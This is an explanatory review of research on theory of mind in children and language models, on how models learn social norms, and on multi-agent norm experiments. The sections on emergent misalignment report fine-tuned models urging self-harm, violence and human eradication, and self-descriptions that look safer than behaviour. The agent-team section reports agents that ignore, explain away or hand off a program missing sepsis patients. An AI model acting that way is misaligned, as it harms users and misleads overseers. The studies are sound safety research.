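In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it. The test works only if his belief is false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the chocolate is.

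None of the three-year-olds got this right, and children began to succeed between the ages of four and six, as Zimmer (2025) recounts in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Many later experiments had similar results. A 2001 meta-analysis found that fewer than 20% of children aged two and a half pass such tests, and about half pass a year later. The youngest children mostly choose the place where the chocolate really is rather than guessing, since a child who guessed between two cupboards would be right half the time.

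### What babies' eyes seemed to show

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published a version of the task for babies who can't yet talk. Fifteen-month-olds watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the adult seeing. When the adult had missed the move, the babies looked longer if she reached for the box that held the toy than if she reached for the one where she had left it. Babies often look longer at events they don't expect, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the babies expected her to act on her false belief.

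Victoria Southgate and colleagues thought the babies might only have understood that the adult didn't know where the toy was. In 2007, they tested whether 25-month-olds could predict where a mistaken person would go. A puppet bear hid a ball in one of two boxes while an actor watched. In one condition, she also saw the ball move to the second box. In the other, she was distracted and missed the move. The bear then took the ball away while her back was turned. When she turned round, the toddlers looked towards the box where she should have believed the ball was. The ball was gone, so they weren't just looking at its real location.

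These findings started a long argument about what the children understood. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that the children might have learned a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule would predict where Maxi will search, but it wouldn't by itself give a child a reason to excuse someone who took the wrong coat. Heyes proposed an even simpler explanation, that babies look longer when the colours, shapes and movements in front of them differ more from what they have just seen. Others think people have two mindreading systems, a fast but inflexible one that babies have and a slower one that develops by about the age of four. Even the meaning of a long look is uncertain, because, as *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) points out, it could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

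### The failed replications

Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the results. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues failed to reproduce Southgate's finding with 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again in a preregistered experiment with 78 children aged 25 months (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). Louisa Kulke and colleagues also failed to reproduce it in 2018. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 younger toddlers looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief, which was no better than chance.

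Two of the original researchers then joined a larger attempt, described in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). The two labs followed the original procedure as closely as possible with 160 toddlers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to where the actor was about to go, even in the warm-up trials, when nobody had a false belief. If toddlers don't predict an ordinary action, the experiment can't show whether they would take a false belief into account.

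Some attempts to replicate Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment have also failed. Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind, which used several methods and included some on adults, and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. A 2019 meta-analysis also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with large effects. Toddlers may still understand false beliefs, but these experiments are no longer good evidence that they do.

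### What ManyBabies 2 tested

Baillargeon, Southgate, Perner and some of their critics joined the ManyBabies network's effort to design a better experiment. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, based on data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, from 47 laboratories. Zimmer, who worked on the project, reprints the full report.

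Toddlers and adults watched cartoons of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse ran into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two exits and hid in a box beside it. While the bear followed through the tunnel, out of sight, an eye tracker or webcam recorded which exit the viewer was watching. In four warm-up cartoons, the bear always came out on the mouse's side, and both groups looked there in advance more often than chance. Over the four cartoons, these anticipatory looks became more common in adults and less common in toddlers.

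In the test cartoon, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched this move or turned away before the mouse reached either box. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. The table shows roughly what share of the time spent watching the two exits went to the one nearest the mouse. These shares were calculated from the team's statistical model.

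| | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

As the team had predicted, adults expected a bear that knew where the mouse was to go to it, and an ignorant bear to go the wrong way. Toddlers looked towards the mouse in both cases, but more when the bear didn't know where it was. This difference was fairly clear in their looking time but weak in their first looks.

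The experiment tested whether toddlers distinguish knowing from not knowing, not whether they understand false beliefs. The ignorant bear never saw the mouse enter a box, so it had no reason to believe that the mouse was in either one. The team tested this distinction first because, according to most theories, children grasp it earlier. The team planned to move on to false beliefs only if the simpler test worked, which it did for adults but not for toddlers.

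Toddlers may have found the cartoons too complicated. When the bear watched the mouse change boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about three times. Toddlers did so about once and mostly followed the mouse, so they may have missed that the bear was watching. The team also suggests an explanation that gives toddlers more credit. They may have expected the mouse to signal to the lost bear so that the game could continue, but nobody has tested this.

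The result probably doesn't show that toddlers can't tell who knows what, because younger children seem to do so in person. In earlier experiments, one-year-olds helped an adult who didn't know something but not one who did. The cartoons may be a poor test of what toddlers understand. But if toddlers don't show even this simpler ability in the best cartoons that experts on both sides could design, similar films can't yet support the claim that toddlers understand false beliefs.

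### Mindreading as a taught skill

In 2014, Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith compared learning to read minds with learning to read print. Mindreaders infer thoughts from a frown or a glance, much as readers work out meaning from marks on a page. Both skills take years to develop, and people who already have them help children learn them. A father teaches mindreading when he explains that Grandma is searching the drawer because she thinks her glasses are there. Heyes and Frith allow that babies may start with simpler abilities to anticipate what people will do, but they think children learn from others how to reason about beliefs.

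The comparison can't rule out that mindreading is inherited, because people had minds to read long before they had writing. Better evidence comes from experiments that change how much children hear or practise. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers to use sentences such as "the boy said that he kissed Grover", which contain an inner clause that may be false. These children improved on false-belief tests, while children who practised a different kind of complex sentence did not. Zimmer cites a more recent experiment in which training in words for mental states helped children under three understand knowledge and ignorance.

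Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until new schools brought many of them together in the late 1970s and 1980s. The first pupils created an early form of one, and later pupils developed it further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned the early form as children used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief task that required very little language. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs and improved on the task.

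These adults had spent many years among other people, so maturity and ordinary social life had evidently not been enough. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children develop a full understanding of belief regardless of what anyone tells them. But the groups were small, and growing up without a full language can affect other abilities that the task requires. The findings also concern deliberate reasoning about beliefs, so a simpler sensitivity to what people know could still develop without language.

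### Could the tests be hiding what children know?

Nativists reply to failures like these that a child can understand beliefs and still fail a test of them. To say where Maxi will look, she has to follow a story, understand the question and stop herself from naming the place where she knows the chocolate is. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Perner found that many children from about the age of three looked towards the place where a character wrongly believed an object was, but more than half of them gave the wrong answer when asked. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the case that infants already reason about goals, knowledge, ignorance and false beliefs.

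Studies of adults give this reply some support. Adults understand false beliefs, but in several experiments their eye movements showed this only weakly. A test that can't reliably detect the ability in adults may also miss it in toddlers.

But psychologists developed the looking experiments to avoid the difficulties of answering questions. When these experiments fail as well, nativists need a different explanation, such as that the babies had too much to watch or remember. Each explanation may be correct, but the theory risks becoming impossible to disprove unless nativists specify in advance which tests babies should pass. For now, the reply leaves open the possibility that infants read minds but gives little reason to believe they do.

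### Language models take the same tests

Language models can answer questions about Maxi directly. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then showed that such success could be fragile. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the older GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

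In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Its answers to further questions suggested that it could often work out what the speaker hadn't known but tended not to commit to an answer. So the nativists' distinction between having an ability and showing it applies to machines too.

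Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which makes them harder to mislead. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude and other models from 2025. All of them solved the basic false-belief tasks, and nearly all solved harder ones about what one person thinks another believes. The researchers also wrote 14 new problems based on Ullman's alterations. On ten of these, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off.

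Almost every model failed the other four. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look for it on the chest, and its reasoning called the problem a "classic false belief task". But the flower isn't inside anything, so it should be visible when Adu comes home. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. Claude's wording also suggests that it matched the story to a famous test and missed the difference. More recent models may well avoid the mistake, but errors like this would matter for judging whether someone broke a norm, because a small detail can decide whether they had an excuse.

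A model can also predict what someone thinks without using the prediction, so Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games against computer opponents. One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player can do better by tracking the opponent's habits, and better still by realising that the opponent is tracking the player's habits too. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed the human players.

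In another game, the model played an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Weaker models improved greatly when the experimenters asked them to predict the employer's choice first and used the prediction to pick the best response. But one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher score in this game doesn't always mean better mindreading.

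### How the ability develops in a network

Researchers can't see what text the most advanced commercial models learned from, so they use open models to study how the ability arises. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 of these models 192 short stories in which a character either sees or misses someone moving an object. Each story stops just before the last word, as in "John looks for the book in the…". The experimenters then compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible endings:

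$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{original place})}{p(\text{new place})}$$

If the model gives a probability of 40% to "box", the original place, and 10% to "basket", the new one, the score is 2. The score should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the score changed reliably depending on what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. These were fairly small models, so the results are better evidence of what can be learned from text than of the limits of today's best systems.

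Both models and people were more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…", even though what John had seen was the same. English speakers often say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it is wrong, and a model could learn this association from text. The effect of wording was about as large in people as in the average model, so experience of language could explain it. But what the character had seen made a much bigger difference to people's answers than to any model's.

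Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed models through training. The models succeeded on false-belief stories only if they were large enough and had trained on a lot of text, and success came late in pretraining. They usually learned to track simpler facts first, such as where an object was and who had moved it. When a story didn't mention what the character thought, even the best base models did worse than chance on false beliefs, tending to choose the object's real location, as two-year-olds do. Post-training considerably improved the largest model's performance on these stories.

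The largest model was still inconsistent at tracking what characters knew. As it got better at some false-belief stories late in pretraining, it got worse at some stories in which the character had seen everything. Part of its improvement may therefore have come from a growing tendency to choose the object's original location regardless of what the character knew. The model also confused one character's knowledge with another's. When it was asked about the person who had moved the object, and who must therefore know where it was, its answers changed depending on what the other character had seen.

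Some evidence suggests that language models keep beliefs and facts apart internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models reading false-belief stories. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, that could identify both what the character believed and what was true from the models' internal activity. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity along the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' answers, which suggests that the information plays a part in producing them.

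### What a model's success can show about children

Nobody built a mindreading mechanism into these networks, yet they learned to track false beliefs, often well. This counts against any claim that experience alone could never teach this ability, but it doesn't show that children learn it the same way. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that one model's match with human behaviour is at most "proof of possibility", because the model may reach the same answers by a different process. The networks also learned from text written by people who could already read minds, and that text carries its writers' priors.

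Rivière and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the others, and found that they performed at chance whatever their size. Even that much text was thousands of times more language than a child hears, so children must have some advantage over these models. The advantage could be an inherited mechanism, but it could also be that children see people's faces, take part in conversations and find out when they have misunderstood someone. Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by training models on a realistic amount of speech to children, with and without talk about what people think.

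None of this is strong evidence about babies, because a fifteen-month-old knows too few words to have learned about false beliefs from conversation. If a reliable experiment showed that babies of that age understand false beliefs, a model's success with text could not explain how, and Heyes would need to show that babies can learn this from watching people. Language models are more relevant to four-year-olds, who can say where Maxi will look but have already heard years of talk about what people think and want.

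## What language models learn about norms from text, and whether they act on it

A model trained on enough human writing should be able to predict what people approve of. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using 555 scenarios that paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviours were on a scale from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario got about 40 ratings. In 2025, four language models estimated the average rating that Americans would give.

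The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the real averages, and what share of the 555 people gave ratings further away. People could answer only in whole numbers, which adds to their error, so the last column uses rounded estimates for the models too.

| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
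| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Even after rounding, the comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people only gave their own. If half the raters give kissing at the cinema a 3 and the other half give it a 6, the average is 4.5. Every rater is then 1.5 points off, even those who know that opinion is divided, while a model that answers 4 or 5 is off by only 0.5.

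Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared standard rather than their own taste. That is probably true of fighting at a job interview, but less so of flirting on a bus. People might have done much better if the experimenters had asked them, like the models, to guess the average. The result shows that the models know average American opinion very well, but not that they understand norms better than people do.

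The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the cinema between 1.0 and 1.9, while people rated it 4.0, perhaps because mumbling is the most considerate way to talk there. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more appropriate than people did, perhaps because it is more welcome in films and novels than in real life. Three rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, and Strimling and colleagues suspect that the people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Models from different companies are trained on similar text, so they may have picked up the same gaps and exaggerations.

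Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this knowledge. But all four models were assistants that developers had also post-trained, partly to give answers people like, and this may have taught them something about what people approve of. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would need to give the same scenarios to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Since none of the four models had lived among people, the result still counts against the idea that a learner must do so to know their norms.

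### Whose norms the models know

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the test to 90 societies. More than 25,000 people, most of them students, had rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

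The models were good at estimating which behaviours a given society finds more acceptable than others. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. They were much less accurate about how societies differ. The estimated differences were only 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimates and real ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, and at most 0.40 after correcting for noise.

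Understating the differences isn't a mistake in itself, because someone who knows little about how societies differ should guess that they are fairly similar. If a forecaster's estimates have a correlation of $r$ with the truth, the average squared error is smallest when

$$\text{spread of the estimates} = r \times \text{true spread}$$

With a correlation of about 0.3, the models should have estimated differences between societies only about 30% as large as the real ones. Their estimated differences were larger than that. The more serious problem is that the estimates often failed to show which societies were more tolerant of a behaviour.

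The models' accuracy also varied by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when a behaviour might seem vulgar. If so, text is a poor source for norms that people rarely write about, such as when to keep quiet, though a child can learn these by watching others.

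Asking in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in 16 societies. It also made the models' estimates differ more from one society to another, though still less than the real ratings did. But in a further test with four societies, these larger differences matched the real ones better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the differences between them in either English or Arabic.

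When the question named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. This default works as a prior about whose norms apply, and it could lead an assistant to apply the wrong norms when its user lives somewhere else.

The models also did much worse relative to individual people than in the American study. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 46% of respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. In the society where GPT-5.4 did worst, it came closer than only 2% of respondents. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but success in the United States evidently doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

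The models were even less accurate about how norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier in 26 societies that an older survey had covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other three got it right for 46% to 52%, which is worse than the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive.

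### A narrow lesson that changes conduct broadly

In Heyes's terms, these tests all measure something like commentary, whereas alignment requires compliance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily a model's conduct can change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

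*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to a preregistered set of 48. When Betley and colleagues instead presented the flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author.

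This fits Leibo and colleagues' theory, in which a person decides what to do partly by asking "what kind of person am I?". A model trained to write sabotaged code for people who trust it may come to play the kind of character who would do that. Such a character would also give dangerous advice, while one who writes flawed code to teach students about security would not.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation in a model's internal activity, which they broke into recurring patterns called features. The feature that pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona".

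Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and adjusting features in a misaligned model could bring it almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model therefore learns both norms and the behavior of people who break them from human text, and both become part of its alignment prior.

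Nadaf tested whether a model already represents a villainous persona before fine-tuning. He compared the model's internal activity when it read the same answer as the words of a reckless speaker and of a careful one, and found a small set of directions in that activity that distinguished the two speakers across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method didn't separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. Nadaf used one fairly small model that developers had already post-trained, so it is unclear whether the directions came from pretraining.

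A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the alignment a model acquired earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues this for models fine-tuned on insecure code. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in models that had received no safety training and so had little alignment to lose. But OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became weaker in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of these restored good behaviour. A model may therefore lose some of its good character as well as taking on a bad one.

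Other results suggest that the effect is less reliable than the original experiment implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment seemed to vanish after a few good examples, but that the lengths of the training answers explained most of this apparent recovery. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the classroom version, so its answers did not show the contrast that supports the persona explanation.

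Domingues and colleagues made the widest comparison, with eight models and thirteen sets of training data. They measured the change in each kind of bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

If a model behaved badly in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.5. The average $\Delta$ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models are safer, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on it.

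### Whether a misaligned model still knows the norms

Emergent misalignment shows a gap between knowing norms and following them only if the model still knows the norms after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it does. In six of their eight models, average scores on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points, though several of these models behaved much worse. The other two lost about six or seven points. However, none of these tests covered norms.

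In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), researchers had misaligned models judge their own answers against ethical principles and used those judgments to retrain them. The models returned to good behaviour from every stage of misalignment, and the researchers concluded that the models could still tell right from wrong. A model that could not recognise its harmful answers could hardly have corrected itself this way.

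Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effects with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, asked the models to choose between good and bad intentions, and had them rate their own harmfulness.

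The table shows the results for the trivia models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), averaged over the three sizes.

| | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful intentions chosen | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The misaligned models described themselves as harmful, which suggests that they still had a fairly ordinary idea of harm. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of their answers. The models also answered a questionnaire about moral values differently after the training that misaligned them, but it asked how well each statement described them, so they may still have known what other people value.

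After the corrective training, the models' self-descriptions improved more than their answers did. The models almost always chose good intentions when describing themselves, but their answers still scored much higher for harm than the original models' average of 0.07. The largest model recovered best, with its harm score falling to 0.18, and most of the gap between self-descriptions and answers came from the two smaller models. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. Even so, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-descriptions would have thought them safer than they were.

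A more direct experiment would have a model predict the average ratings for Strimling and colleagues' 555 scenarios before and after it became misaligned. If its predictions stayed accurate while its behavior got worse, that would clearly separate knowledge of norms from compliance with them. None of these studies ran this experiment, so the evidence that knowledge of norms survives misalignment is good but indirect.

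### When a team of agents leaves the problem to someone else

A model's conduct can also get worse without bad training. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by writing and running code. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

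One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

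The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

Teams usually accepted worse results than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But the gap didn't always grow with capability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

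Another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that bystanders were slower to help in an emergency if they thought others were present.

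On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap by 84%, to 4 points. This does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap, and on the news task they consistently explained part of it for only one model.

Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety requirements document. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and the agents in the original teams followed the norm of staying within their assigned tasks at the expense of the norm of preventing harm. A single agent rarely faces this conflict because it is responsible for the whole job.

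This failure shows that we can't tell how a model will behave in a group by testing it alone with one user. It doesn't show that the models lack something people inherit, because people fail in the same way. The models may even have learned this failure from accounts of human organisations.

### Which of the four views the gap supports

The theories of Sripada and Stich, of Heyes, and of Byrnes all allow for a learner that knows norms without following them, so a gap between knowing and following isn't evidence for one theory over the others. The gap counts most against an optimistic version of the learning-from-text view, which holds that a model can be relied on to act on the human values it has learned from text.

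The breadth of emergent misalignment is more informative. In Sripada and Stich's theory, each stored rule produces its own motive, so learning to write bad code should weaken few rules besides those about honest work. In Heyes's theory, implicit processes also build compliance from particular acts and their consequences. Neither theory is about language models, and neither gives an obvious reason why learning to write bad code should make a learner recommend violence. Leibo and colleagues' theory gives one, because in it the same answer to "what kind of person am I?" affects every decision.

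The evidence therefore best supports the learning-from-text view as an explanation of how models come to follow norms, but that view is less reassuring than it seemed. A model that behaves well because it is playing a good character may stop behaving well if something changes the character, and a few hundred wrong trivia answers are enough to change it in some models.

The experiments give Byrnes's view less support. Before the bad training, the models behaved well in almost every test, though nobody had built in the circuit he proposes. Nadaf's gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. But these models hadn't learned from text alone, because their developers had also post-trained them to behave as people want. If that training rewarded answers people approved of, it may have partly served the purpose that Byrnes assigns to an inborn reward. His prediction also concerns agents that learn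 mainly by reinforcement, and none of these experiments tested one.

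## Machine experiments that add or withhold a built-in bias

To test whether a built-in bias affects how artificial agents learn norms, researchers can give some agents a reward or an assumption, withhold it from others, and train both in the same world. They can't do the equivalent with children, which would mean raising a child without some of her genes. Several research teams have run such experiments with agents in simple video-game worlds. These agents aren't trained on text, so unlike language models they can't pick up people's priors from it. If they come to follow norms, it must be because of what their designers built in, what they learned from one another, or both.

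### How a pointless rule helped agents learn a useful one

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time in a small world full of coloured berries. The agents saw only the pixels around them and could move, turn and fire a "punishing beam". Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it had difficulty learning which kind was poisonous.

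The experimenters built in two things. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Hitting a marked agent earned 15 points, nearly as much as four berries, while hitting an unmarked one cost 20. The target lost 35 points either way. If $p$ is the chance that a target is marked, hitting it pays on average only when

$$15p - 20(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.57$$

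Nothing rewarded the agents directly for obeying. They had to learn to recognise offenders, hit them, and avoid the berries that got them hit.

Some groups had no ban, some had a ban on the poisonous berry, and some had a ban on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Only the groups with a ban learned to avoid the poison, and they ended up with more points even counting the points lost to punishment.

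Surprisingly, the groups with the extra "silly rule" did even better for part of the training, which lasted about a billion steps. They scored significantly higher from roughly 300 million to 600 million steps, though the difference in the last third of that period is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

The silly rule probably helped by giving agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken, so a second rule gives agents more chances to learn it. They have to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately. Among the 15 groups that banned only the poisonous berry, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. The correlation was weaker among the silly-rule groups (−0.39) and not significant.

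Köster and colleagues also put trained agents alone in an empty room with one berry. The agents still avoided the forbidden kinds, even though nobody was there to punish them. This resembles the habits that Heyes describes, but the experimenters had switched off learning for the test, so the agents could not learn that eating a forbidden berry now went unpunished. Byrnes would expect their avoidance to fade once they learned this.

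Heyes thinks that children's early enforcement builds on early compliance. The agents learned to enforce before they learned to comply, but the design made this order likely, since punishing was rewarded from the start and obeying benefited an agent only once others punished well. The experiment is better evidence about which motives a learner needs than about the order of learning. Sripada and Stich's learner has motives both to punish and to comply. In this experiment, a built-in reward for punishing was enough to produce both behaviours, although the agents complied only because others' punishment had made disobedience less rewarding. Köster and colleagues call the built-in reward "hefty" and say they haven't shown how one like it would evolve.

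### A motive to punish what the group punishes

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were forbidden, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents decide in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent had an extra network, called a classifier, that learned from a record of every punishment in the group to predict what the group would punish. This fits the later view of Leibo and colleagues that norms come from patterns of approval and disapproval.

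The designers also built in a reward for punishing when the group would:

$$\text{extra reward} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent punishes something it predicts the group would punish} \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes anything else} \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't punish} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. The built-in bias differs from Byrnes's Approval Reward because it rewards an agent for joining in the group's disapproval rather than for being liked. The agents had to learn to comply from being hit. A first hit froze an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards took away 10 points.

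In one game, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting only one. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. Agents took on the colour of whatever they had last planted and tended to turn grey when they ate, which made it easy to spot those who left the planting to others.

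Vinitsky and colleagues ran the game 20 times with the built-in motive and compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm without it. With the motive, the most common colour grew to more than half of the berries on average, compared with a third in an even mix. These groups also earned more. They punished about as often as the others, so the gain must have come from punishing different behaviour. In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Those with the motive again earned more, but in this game they also punished more often.

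The motive helped agents agree, but some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. Only agents with the motive could use the classifier's prediction when choosing what to do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the motive alone.

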